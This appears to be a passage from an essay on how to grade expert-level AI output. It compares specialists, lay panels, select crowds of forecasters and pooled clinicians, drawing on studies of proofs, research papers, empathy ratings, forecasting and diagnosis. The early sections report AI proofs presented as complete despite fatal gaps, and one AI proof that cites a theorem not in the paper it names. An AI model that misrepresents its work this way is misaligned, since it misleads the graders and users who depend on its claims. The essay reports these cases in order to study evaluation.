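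The second round was more formal. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten new problems and recruited 30 mathematicians to referee the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one. Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that passed, so the referees were willing to accept an AI's proof.

One solution they rejected, to a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation, was presented as complete. Its key step relied on a published result holding everywhere, but the result holds only "almost everywhere", a technical phrase that allows exceptions, and those exceptions were the whole difficulty. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that this error "would be subtle for a non-expert to isolate", and all three referees recommended rejection. Another solution cited a theorem from a paper by Larry Guth, who had set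 the problem. The theorem isn't in the paper, and it was essentially the statement the AI had to prove. A diligent non-specialist could have caught that error by opening the paper.

The referees often saw solutions that explained routine steps in great detail but skipped the hardest ones, sometimes appealing to "standard arguments". This is a particular problem for moderately qualified graders because the steps they can check are the ones the AI tends to get right, so careful checking may make them more confident in a proof that fails. However, neither round had less specialized mathematicians grade the same proofs, so First Proof shows what specialists can find but not how many other graders would have missed it.

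### Research judged by the people who did it

Open-ended research rarely fails because of a single false statement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had one question, six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate funds for experiments. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1.

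The first paper was about the personas that language models adopt. David Africa, one of the original authors, called its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand" and thought the choices behind them had been made after the results were in. The traits it studied looked hand-picked, and one of its measures was possibly circular. The second paper was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for. Its agent tried a few warning signals and, when none worked, concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original, called this "a huge leap", an objection any careful reader could make. He also saw that much of the paper's contribution repeated earlier work, which only someone who knows the literature could spot.

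The agents had already sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same criticisms. But the AI reviews listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight, adding caveats instead of starting again. One AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. So the original authors' contribution was largely to recognize which faults were fatal. An evaluator who only counted the faults each grader found would miss that advantage.

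This is thin evidence about specialists in general. It covers only two papers, the authors knew that an AI had written them, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Africa and Nguyen were also co-authors of the study. No outside reviewers graded the same papers for comparison, though ordinary conference reviewing would have been a weak check. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Kirgis and colleagues partly blame software that assigns papers to reviewers from other fields. More reviewers per paper might also have made decisions more consistent.

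### When specialists judge a different quality

When graders judge conversation or prose, it is harder to say that one group is mistaken. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* reports how experts, crowd workers and AI models rated 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The ratings covered 21 questions, such as how much the supporter gave advice or showed understanding. The three experts' median agreement was 0.58 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. They agreed well on practical advice (0.77), which a reader can point to in the text, but poorly on whether a reply communicated an understanding of the person's feelings (0.29).

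The AI judge agreed with the experts most on the questions where the experts agreed with each other, with a correlation of 0.67 across the 21 questions. For crowd workers, the correlation was only 0.17. If they had been judging the same qualities as the experts, only less carefully, they should have shown the same pattern. The weak correlation suggests that they understood some of the questions differently, but it could also reflect random error, because there were fewer than three crowd ratings per judgment on average.

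In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) set out to separate the qualities of a supportive reply. Suppose someone writes that a friend canceled dinner because she no longer cares. A reply can soothe ("that sounds painful"), reframe the event ("she may have had a bad week") or endorse the writer's view ("she clearly doesn't value you"). They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answer about 3,000 Reddit posts three times each: with no special instructions, as a close friend and as a therapist. Replies written as a friend agreed with the writer's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than those written as a therapist. Lay raters still found the two almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4.

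The raters were right about what they found helpful. But helpfulness ratings don't measure whether a chatbot reinforces people's grievances, no matter how many raters there are.

Chi and colleagues also asked the lay raters directly whether each reply endorsed the writer's view, which tests whether they can detect what specialists detect. Two raters from a university counseling program had coded 60 of the replies and both marked endorsement in 30 instances. The majority of about three lay raters caught 18 of these, or 60%. With so few instances, the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. When both trained raters marked endorsement as absent, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time.

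Those results favor the specialists, but endorsement was also where the two trained raters agreed least, with a kappa of 0.40. The average lay rating agreed with the average trained rating about as well, at 0.41, although averaging raised that figure by removing some random error from both sides. Individual lay raters hardly agreed with one another on endorsement, so much of their error was probably random, and a panel of ten or twenty lay raters might have caught more.

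Trained writers and ordinary readers can also disagree about fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had AI models and writers from graduate programs imitate the styles of 50 well-known authors. When the models worked from prompts alone, readers with training in writing strongly preferred the human passages, while lay readers' preferences were mixed. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on each author's complete works, the trained readers preferred the AI's passages, so their earlier preference was not just loyalty to human writers. A publisher deciding what will sell might still care more about the lay readers.

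### Disagreement, scarcity and slips

Specialists disagree among themselves, as critics of small specialist panels point out. On translations from Chinese, the strictest of Freitag's six professionals deducted an average of 6.27 points per segment and the most lenient deducted 3.50, while the machine systems' averages ranged only from 5.03 to 5.85. If a different professional had marked each system, differences in strictness could have decided the ranking. Freitag and colleagues avoided this by having each professional mark all ten translations of the same documents, so that a strict marker lowered every system's score.

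Mathematicians disagree less about whether a proof works than about how to classify its flaws. In the second round of First Proof, referees debated whether one solution needed major revisions or deserved rejection, but they agreed that it had a major gap. On another solution, one referee asked for minor revisions and the other called it essentially flawless, but both considered the mathematics correct. Experts do sometimes disagree about validity, as they did over one of Aletheia's proofs from the first round. *RMA* handled such disagreements by assigning at least three experts to each problem and reporting the result as inconclusive unless they were unanimous. Such disagreement is a good reason to hire three specialists instead of one, but it does little to support replacing them with people who can't follow the disputed step.

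The scarcity of specialists is a more serious problem. Even for university-level proofs, *QEDBENCH* (2026) used 48 graders and more than 1,000 hours of grading, matching each grader to problems in the areas where they had published. Some had only taken doctoral-level courses, so not all were leading specialists. The second round of First Proof brought mathematicians to Harvard for two days to grade 39 solutions. One of the AI systems had attempted all ten problems for $117. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each review took days and required an expert on that exact question. As AI output gets cheaper, specialists will be able to read a smaller share of it.

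An evaluator can get more use out of specialists by having them check cheaper graders. Chi and colleagues compared two AI judges with the trained raters on 60 replies and found kappas of 0.63 to 0.72. The same AI judges scored 8,930 replies. But if the AI judges and the trained raters miss the same problems, this kind of check won't reveal them.

The third objection is that nobody catches a lone specialist's mistake. Specialists do make mistakes, as the radiologists who overlooked the gorilla did. In First Proof's second round, a referee questioned a step that follows from a formula in linear algebra textbooks. A second and third specialist reduce the risk. If each has an 80% chance of noticing a fault and they err independently, one misses it 20% of the time, but all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. Real specialists share training and habits, so the true figure will be higher. The evaluator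 also has to act on a well-founded objection even if only one specialist raises it. First Proof assigned two or three referees to every solution, and *QEDBENCH* assigned two graders where possible, with a third to settle disputes.

### Reference answers set by specialists

Studies that compare specialists with other graders often use specialists' judgments as the reference answers, which can make specialists look more accurate than they are. Suppose a committee of specialists judges 100 AI answers, each either sound or faulty, and gets ten wrong. A new specialist with similar training makes 13 mistakes, eight of them the same as the committee's. A lay panel also makes 13 mistakes, but none of the committee's. Both are right on 87 answers, but when scored against the committee's verdicts, the specialist gets 93 and the panel gets 77.

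| | Agrees with the truth | Agrees with the committee |
|---|---|---|
| New specialist | 87% | 93% |
| Lay panel | 87% | 77% |

The two are equally accurate, but the committee's verdicts create a 16-point gap between them. If the committee made no mistakes, the gap would disappear.

Several of the comparisons above are open to this objection. Freitag and colleagues treated the professionals' error marking as a "platinum standard", so any quality that crowd workers valued and professionals didn't could only count against the crowd. Chi and colleagues used the trained raters' marks to measure what lay raters missed. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on financial, legal and biomedical texts that experts had labelled. It left out non-expert graders because they might not produce satisfactory labels, so its results can't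 show whether they would. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned First Proof's referee reports into a test for AI proof checkers, with 24 errors in 16 proofs. It classed three proofs as correct and treated them as error-free by definition.

A similar problem arises when graders compare an answer too closely with a specialist's own solution. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge compared AI-written proofs of Euclid's propositions with those in Thomas Heath's edition. Two people with mathematical training reviewed the 29 proofs it had flagged as wrong and overturned three of the verdicts. In those cases, the proposition concerned only square numbers, but the judge had penalized the AI for leaving out cubes, which Heath's proof also covered. To avoid this problem, *QEDBENCH* required graders to give full credit to any complete proof,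 even if its approach differed from the reference solution.

Mathematics can avoid this circularity because a counterexample is valid no matter who finds it. Specialists can also recognize when an answer is better than their own. Tammy Kolda, who wrote question 10 of the original First Proof, judged the best AI solution better than hers because it needed less computation. She had missed its main idea, which she called obvious in hindsight, and she planned to borrow from the solution.

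Translation has no equally firm check. The professional translators in Freitag's study picked out the human translations without being told which they were, so they were detecting a real difference. But they were judging other professionals' work, and their preference may partly reflect shared training. For emotional support, the best test would be what happens to people afterwards, such as whether those who receive endorsing replies stay angry for longer. Chi and colleagues did not measure this, so their study doesn't show whether the trained raters were right to worry about endorsement.

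## The case for a small group chosen by track record: forecasting tournaments

A select crowd is a small group chosen for measured accuracy. Its proponents hope it will avoid the problems of both a large panel, which can outvote its best members, and a lone specialist, whose mistakes nobody catches. Most of the evidence comes from forecasting, because researchers can score thousands of people against how events turned out, without asking a committee of experts for reference answers.

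### Why a few good judges can be enough

The psychologists Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick coined the term "select crowd" in a 2014 paper. After running simulations and examining 90 archival data sets, they recommended ranking judges by past accuracy and averaging the judgments of the top five or so.

Five judges provide most of the gain from averaging because the first few reduce error the most. If judges make independent errors of equal size, the average of five has 80% less error variance than a single judge, and adding five more removes only another 10 percentage points. The added judges also rank lower. Suppose ten people score an AI answer out of 100, with no shared error and typical random errors of 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 points.

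| Judges averaged | Typical error of the mean |
|---|---|
| Best 1 | 6.0 points |
| Best 2 | 4.6 |
| Best 3 | 4.1 |
| Best 5 | 3.6 |
| Best 7 | 3.7 |
| All 10 | 4.1 |

To see when another judge helps, let v be the average error variance of the k judges already in the group. Their mean has an error variance of v/k. Adding a judge with variance w changes that to (kv + w)/(k + 1)², which is an improvement only if

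w < v × (2 + 1/k)

A judge whose variance is much more than twice the group's average therefore makes the mean worse, even if that judge knows something about the question. In the example, the sixth judge barely improves the mean (a variance of 144 against a limit of 145), and the seventh makes it worse. An evaluator could keep the weaker judges and give them less weight, but that requires estimating every judge's accuracy. As *A hypothesis test algorithm* (2024) points out, those estimates are never perfect, so no weighting scheme is guaranteed to beat a simple average.

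Relying on the single best judge is risky because a good record is partly luck. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012, early draft) gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate of about 50 economists in a Wall Street Journal survey for the second half of 2005. In the next half-year, his forecasts ranked 34th for GDP growth and 32nd for inflation. Disease forecasting shows the same risk. On 54 questions in *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, only six individuals beat the plain average of everyone's forecasts, and none beat a weighted and adjusted version of it.

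In the 2012 draft, Mannes and colleagues compared the methods on 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies and about 28,000 economists' forecasts of six US indicators. They ranked people by their record before each question, then measured how much smaller each method's error was than the average person's.

| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Person with the best record | 25% smaller | 10% smaller |
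| Average of everyone | 37% smaller | 21% smaller |
| Average of a small group with the best records | 42% smaller | 24% smaller |

The small groups, of two to ten people, clearly beat the person with the best record, but their lead over the average of everyone could have been due to chance in both columns. Ranking on the latest period alone gave small groups a significant lead over that average for the economists, but not for the laboratory estimates. These data support small groups more strongly as a way to save money than as a way to gain accuracy.

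The best method also depends on how the judges differ. Tisdall (2026), in *Evidence-based Decision Making*, summarizes the published simulations, which used crowds of 50. They varied how widely the judges differed in skill and how often two judges landed on opposite sides of the truth (bracketing). Averaging everyone works best when skill is similar and bracketing is common. When skill varies widely and most people err in the same direction, as when only one grader knows the right dose, the best judge does better alone. Select crowds did reasonably well across these conditions, and having slightly more or fewer than five members made little difference.

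### A select crowd of thousands

Goldstein, McAfee and Suri (2014), in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, tested selection on a much larger crowd. In the Fantasy Premier League, each participant manages an imaginary team of real soccer players and each week names one of them captain, whose points count double. Goldstein and colleagues treated each choice of captain as a vote. They used results and experience from earlier seasons to predict how well each of 61,635 managers would do, and ranked the managers by that prediction. They then calculated how many points the most popular captain would have earned in each of the 38 weeks of the 2012/13 season.

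Copying a random manager's captains would have earned 212 points on average, and following the whole crowd's favorites would have earned about 280. Every group of top-ranked managers, up to the top 10,000, earned more than 300. Yet 93% of those 10,000 managers earned 300 or fewer with their own choices, so the group did better than most of its members.

The best group size is therefore not always five. A single vote for a captain carries little information, and the managers' records explained only about a fifth of the variation in their later scores, so the ranking was rough. Goldstein and colleagues also built a simple model in which the best voter is right 80% of the time and each further voter's advantage over a coin toss is 2% smaller than the previous voter's. In this model, a majority vote is most accurate with 61 voters. With 10,000, it is less accurate than the best voter alone, even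 though every voter is right more than half the time. Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that all voters are equally accurate.

### The Brier score

Researchers usually rank forecasters by their Brier scores, a measure the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. In Tisdall's example, a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

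Forecasters get the best score on average by giving their honest probability. If the true chance of rain is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 90% can expect 0.25, which is worse.

Brier's original version adds the squared errors for every possible outcome, here both rain and no rain. This doubles the scores above, so they range from 0 to 2, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.5.

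### Superforecasters against a larger crowd

From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, IARPA, ran a forecasting tournament with questions on geopolitics, economics and public health. One team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of people with at least a bachelor's degree. After each season of about nine months, it promoted the top 2% of forecasters in each experimental group and called them superforecasters. The project chose them for their forecasting results, though they also tended to do well on tests of reasoning.

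*Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared elite crowds with larger ones on the 136 questions of the fourth season. Some forecasters answered prediction polls, where each person gives a probability and an algorithm combines the answers. Others traded in prediction markets, where a contract pays out if the event happens and its price serves as the crowd's forecast. The Brier scores below use the 0-to-2 scale.

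| System | Larger crowd | Elite crowd | Elite improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction polls | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) | 23% |
| Prediction markets | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) | 20% |

The elite crowds did significantly better, though each was less than a third the size of the crowd it was compared with. The difference between polls and markets could have been due to chance. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who always gave 72% to the outcome that occurred would score about 0.156, and one who always gave 68% would score about 0.203. The improvement was consistent enough to detect, but it left the forecasts far from certain.

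Choosing better people also mattered more than combining forecasts cleverly. The poll algorithm used recent forecasts and gave the most accurate person in the larger crowd about 16 times the weight of a middling one. It then moved the combined forecast further from 50%, for example from 70% to 78%. This improved the larger crowd's score from 0.228 with a plain average to 0.203. A plain average of the superforecasters scored 0.166.

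However, the larger crowd consisted of people who had not reached the top 2% and newcomers with no record yet, so Atanasov and colleagues compared the elite with a crowd without its proven best members. Pooling everyone, including the superforecasters, and weighting them by past accuracy might have come closer to the elite score.

Two other research groups found that it matters whose forecasts a crowd combines. Robin Hanson, who helped run DAGGRE, another forecasting project in the tournament, reported in Overcoming Bias' *Wanted* that most of the project's value came from a few dozen of its thousands of participants. Budescu and Chen (2015), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, scored judges by how much they improved the group's forecast instead of by their own accuracy, since an accurate judge who repeats what others think adds little. With 1,233 judges and almost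 200 events, weighting the judges who made a positive contribution beat a plain average.

### Telling likely events from unlikely ones

A good Brier score requires both calibration and discrimination. Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. They discriminate well if events that happen get different probabilities from events that don't. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. The score breaks down as follows:

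Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

The superforecasters won because they were better at discrimination, which means telling which events would happen. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so it was the same for every crowd. In the polls, calibration error was almost equal, at 0.009 for the superforecasters and 0.008 for the larger crowd, but the superforecasters scored 0.44 on discrimination and the larger crowd scored 0.37. The elite market was worse calibrated than the larger one (0.021 against 0.011), but its better discrimination (0.43 against 0.38) made up for that.

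This matters for grading because calibration is the easier of the two to repair. Atanasov and colleagues improved the elite market's score from 0.173 to 0.161 by using one formula to move all its prices away from 50%. Likewise, an evaluator who finds that a panel passes too many AI answers can raise the pass mark, but changing it won't help if the panel can't tell sound answers from faulty ones.

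### How small can the elite crowd be?

The superforecasters in the polls worked in ten teams of 12 to 16. Atanasov and colleagues drew ten samples of each size from two to nine teams and took plain averages. The score, where lower is better, was 0.166 with all ten teams and only rose to 0.176 with two teams (24 to 28 people). All ten two-team samples beat the larger crowd's best score of 0.203.

The researchers did not try fewer than two teams, so their results don't show that five superforecasters would do as well. The superforecasters were also unusually active. On average, they answered more than 70% of the questions and made over five forecasts on each, so the results may not apply to five specialists who each spend an hour on an AI system's output.

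### Selection, practice and teamwork

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection. Superforecasters had at least one season of practice and were invited to workshops, while 62% of the larger crowd had only just joined. Both poll groups worked in teams, so teamwork alone can't explain the gap, but superforecasters could talk to other superforecasters. The market results suggest that these conversations don't explain most of the gap, because traders worked alone and the elite traders' advantage was nearly as large.

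Atanasov and colleagues also did not randomly assign superforecasters to polls and markets. Most returning superforecasters chose polls, where they had worked before. This weakens the comparison between polls and markets more than the comparison between elite and larger crowds.

Finding the 261 superforecasters took three seasons, 346 resolved questions and between 1,000 and 3,000 participants a season. Even a full season gave an imperfect ranking: among poll forecasters who were not promoted, ranks in one season correlated 0.38 with ranks in the next. In the markets the correlation was 0.20, probably because a single large bet could greatly raise or lower a trader's results for the season. Leaving out the people who were promoted probably lowers both figures. Superforecasters who qualified through markets later did about as well as those who qualified through polls, so even a noisy ranking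 can identify good forecasters if the threshold is high enough.

### Superforecasters and domain experts

Half of the Good Judgment Project's questions resolved within about 82 days. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about longer periods. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on artificial intelligence, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results.

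The superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate on questions in the experts' own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. A record of good forecasting therefore predicted accuracy about as well as knowledge of the subject did, and the results don't show that either is unnecessary.

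Pooling forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between the two groups did. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. Individuals failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast beat only the no-change rule, and the evidence for that was weak.

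Both groups also made errors in the same direction, which pooling their forecasts couldn't remove. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% chance to the AI progress that occurred on four tests, and experts gave 24.6%. They gave 2.3% and 8.6% chances to an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which also happened. Superforecasters came closer on the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, predicting $4.50 a kilogram to the experts' $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. With so few questions, many of them on related topics, a handful of such surprises could also have changed the comparison between the groups.

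### AI forecasters

ForecastBench, also run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions that have not yet resolved. Earlier papers claiming AI had beaten superforecasters relied on questions about past events, and *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that many of these papers had trouble keeping later information from the models.

Early in 2026, superforecasters still had a clear lead over AI systems on questions taken from prediction platforms. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, they scored 80.3 and the nearest AI system 75.8, on a scale where guessing 50% every time earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters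 overall. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on the platform questions for the first time.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores dated from July 2024. In that round, the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to their usual method. The institute had cautioned that its statistical method for bridging the two years becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. Good Judgment expected another one-off round to have the same flaw and proposed a continuing contest in which everyone could revise their forecasts.

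The objection is reasonable, since the superforecasters in Atanasov's polls could discuss questions and revise their answers. But the human score was also the median of a group, and a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that comparing it with a single model favored the humans. Cassi's system combines several models, so its July result was closer to a comparison of two groups.

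A second problem is that the AI systems could see the current market price for questions from prediction platforms. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a 0.994 correlation with the prices it was shown. *The copier line* (August 2026) tested whether any entry had improved on those prices. In 527 tests, 442 entries scored worse than the price and none was reliably better, though Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close. Much of a high score on these questions may therefore be due to traders outside the benchmark.

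*FutureEval spring results* (2026), from the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports a contest between ten professionals chosen for their records and the ten AI forecasting programs that had done best on a separate set of questions. The programs could not see the professionals' forecasts. On 99 questions, the professionals led by 1.25 points per question, a margin that could be chance. A year earlier, they had led by about 20. Two programs together did better than one, groups of up to about ten did about as well as two, and larger groups did worse. Evaluators who use AI judges may also find that adding more stops helping and eventually hurts.

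### Building a track record for graders

For AI output such as sales forecasts or predicted experimental results, an evaluator can wait to see who was right. For other output, the evaluator can test graders on items with known answers. *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* describes methods that score people on training images, drop the weaker graders and count only the remaining graders' votes on new images. For written medical advice, evaluators could test graders on answers with planted errors, like the wrong doses in Farrow's study.

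Such a test has to be long. Suppose one candidate is right 80% of the time and another 70%. A test of 25 items ranks the better one first about 79% of the time, and a test of 100 items about 95%. If each item takes an hour, as comparisons in GDPval did, putting 20 candidates through 100 items takes 2,000 hours, about as long as testing one AI model in GDPval. That may be worthwhile for an evaluator who will use the same graders for years, but not for a single study.

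The test items must also require the same knowledge as the real ones. A grader who reliably spots wrong doses may not notice that a treatment is unsuitable for a particular patient. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risks to humanity by 2100, so knowing who had forecast well over three years did little to show whose long-term estimates to trust.

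Some expert-level output may never get a reference answer. Specialists can eventually settle whether a proof is valid, but they may never agree on whether an AI-written paper addressed an important question or whether a legal strategy was the best one. An evaluator can still rank graders on such work by how often they agree with a committee of specialists, but that also rewards graders for sharing the committee's mistakes.

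## Pooled clinicians against individual specialists

Medicine comes closer than forecasting to the choice an AI evaluator faces. Doctors differ in how much they know about a given disease, their time is expensive, and a biopsy or later test often shows who was right. Researchers have used cases with a confirmed diagnosis to compare one specialist with several doctors from other fields.

*Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) uses data from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors write up their own patients as teaching cases for others to diagnose. The study covered 1,572 cases and 2,069 users. About 59% were residents or fellows (doctors still in training), 21% were fully trained attending physicians and 20% were medical students. Each user worked alone and could list several diagnoses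 in order of likelihood. An answer counted as correct if one of its first three diagnoses matched the case author's.

The researchers then formed groups of two to nine people who had worked on the same case and merged their lists with a 1/n rule. A doctor's first diagnosis earns 1 point, the second earns 1/2 and the third earns 1/3, and the group's list ranks diagnoses by total points. Suppose three doctors consider a patient with chest pain:

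| | First (1 point) | Second (1/2) | Third (1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | Heart attack | Pulmonary embolism | Pneumonia |
| Doctor B | Pneumonia | Pulmonary embolism | none |
| Doctor C | Pericarditis | Pulmonary embolism | Heart attack |

Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) comes first with 1.5 points, although no doctor ranked it first. Heart attack and pneumonia follow with 1.33 points each, and pericarditis (inflammation around the heart) misses the top three with 1 point. A steeper rule, which gives 1/4 point for second place and 1/9 for third, would put pulmonary embolism last. Over all the cases, though, the two rules did equally well.

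A single user was right on 62.5% of the cases. Groups of two reached about 75%, groups of five about 80% and groups of nine 85.6%. Groups of nine without attending physicians reached 82.1%, which was not significantly lower.

Barnett and colleagues compared specialists with pooled groups of other doctors on 166 cases, each diagnosed by one of 54 specialists in the relevant field, such as a cardiologist for a heart case. The specialists were right on 66.3% of the cases. The pooled diagnoses of two doctors from other fields were right on 77.7%, and those of nine were right on 85.5%.

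### How far the specialists were ahead to begin with

The specialists were barely more accurate than other doctors, which weakens the apparent case for many moderately qualified graders over one specialist. On cases in the specialists' fields, a single doctor from another field was right 63.9% of the time, only 2.4 percentage points less often than a specialist, and with 166 cases that difference could easily be chance. Two pooled doctors who are each about as good as the specialist should be more accurate than the specialist alone. Barnett and colleagues never compared the groups with several pooled specialists, who would presumably have gained from pooling too.

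The use of teaching cases may explain why the specialists did so little better. Whoever wrote the case had already selected the relevant history, examination findings and test results, and knowing what to look for is a large part of a specialist's skill. The platform also assigned cases to specialties based partly on users' answers, so some specialists may have worked on cases outside their field. In an editorial that MDedge summarized, Fihn said that 62.5% is not very high for individuals. He thought either the cases were hard or many users were inexperienced, and inexperienced clinicians may gain more from pooling.

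The scoring is a smaller concern. Groups often had more chances to be right, because a user could list a single diagnosis while a merged list usually contains at least three, but the extra guesses account for little of the gain. When each user contributed one diagnosis and only the group's first choice counted, groups of nine beat individuals by 19.7 points, compared with 23 points under the more generous scoring. Groups of nine also scored higher, at 70.3% against 62.5%, when only the first diagnosis on the merged list counted and individuals still had three chances.

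Diagnosis also suits pooling better than many grading tasks, because doctors can be wrong in many different ways. Suppose nine doctors are each right 40% of the time and no two make the same mistake. The right diagnosis then gets the most votes whenever at least two doctors name it, which happens 93% of the time. If the same nine doctors, still each right 40% of the time, had to mark an AI system's diagnosis "right" or "wrong", everyone who was wrong would choose the same option, and by Condorcet's formula the majority would be right only 27% of the time. An evaluator could get some of the benefit of pooling diagnoses by asking graders to write down their own answer before they see the AI's.

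Someone then has to decide which answers mean the same thing. Two members of Barnett's team agreed on test cases with a kappa of 0.70, and one of them then scored the whole study by hand. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* describes software that automates this step by matching each answer to a standard medical vocabulary.

### Skin lesions and a wider gap in skill

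Experts had a clearer lead in *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* (Rinner, Kittler and colleagues, 2020). Users of an online training game sorted magnified pictures of skin lesions into seven categories, usually in under five seconds. The 37 experts, who reported more than ten years' experience with such images, were right 68.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for the 1,208 other users. When the researchers took the most common answer from eight non-experts, accuracy rose to 68.5%, about the same as for one expert.

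The label "non-expert" is misleading here, because it covered people with up to ten years of regular practice, and 44% of the people who registered for the game were board-certified dermatologists. The eight-person groups recognized 76.9% of malignant lesions, compared with 74.0% for a single expert, but correctly cleared only 80.1% of benign ones, compared with 85.8%. A clinic that replaced its expert with such a group would probably remove more harmless moles. Rinner and colleagues could not test groups of experts because too few experts had seen each picture.

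### How many votes should it take?

Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, did compare one specialist with several. They used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 radiologists, who had each decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. The radiologists recalled 76.2% of the women with cancer and 33.6% of those without. Wolf and colleagues put random groups of up to 15 radiologists together on a computer and combined their decisions with three rules:

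- Under the majority rule, the group recalls a woman if more than half its members would.
- Under a quorum rule, the group recalls her if the share of members in favor reaches a threshold, which need not be half.
- A weighted quorum also gives more accurate members more say, using the log-odds weights described earlier.

A quorum lets the group decide which mistakes to avoid. If five radiologists had the average rates above and made unrelated mistakes, the number of votes required would have these effects:

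| Votes needed out of five | Women with cancer recalled | Women without cancer recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 54% |
| 3 | 91% | 21% |
| 4 | 66% | 5% |

The threshold should lie between the rate at which members raise false alarms and the rate at which they detect real cases. In a large group, about 76% of members would vote to recall a woman with cancer and about 34% would vote to recall a woman without it, so any threshold between those rates would separate the two cases. If graders notice a certain kind of fault only 40% of the time and raise false alarms 10% of the time, a majority vote would miss the fault, but a quorum of 25% could still catch it.

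Wolf and colleagues first set the quorum halfway between the radiologists' two rates, at about 55%, which is close to a simple majority. The weighted quorum was slightly more accurate overall than the plain quorum, which was more accurate than the majority. All three rules beat the best radiologist in the group. The researchers then adjusted the threshold on half the mammograms and tested it on the other half. Groups of five detected 86.1% of cancers with about as many false alarms as a single radiologist. With a stricter threshold, they cut the false alarm rate from 33.6% to 22.6% while still detecting about as many cancers as a single radiologist.

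The middle row of the table shows that five radiologists with unrelated mistakes would have achieved both improvements at once. The real groups had to choose between them, so many radiologists must have misread some of the same mammograms. That also helps explain why adding radiologists beyond nine helped very little. A study of dermatologists found a similar pattern. According to Innovations Report's *Combining Dermatologists’ Opinions Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Skin Cancer*, three pooled opinions were enough to beat the best individual, and the gains stopped at about ten.

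All of Wolf's readers were radiologists, so the results support hiring several specialists instead of one, but they don't show how well a group of family doctors would read mammograms. The results also come from a test, not from routine screening. Wolf and colleagues suggest saving time by having two radiologists read each mammogram and bringing in others only if the two disagree. An evaluator could do the same with AI answers, though if both graders missed a fault, no one else would review the answer.

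### When one member is much better than the rest

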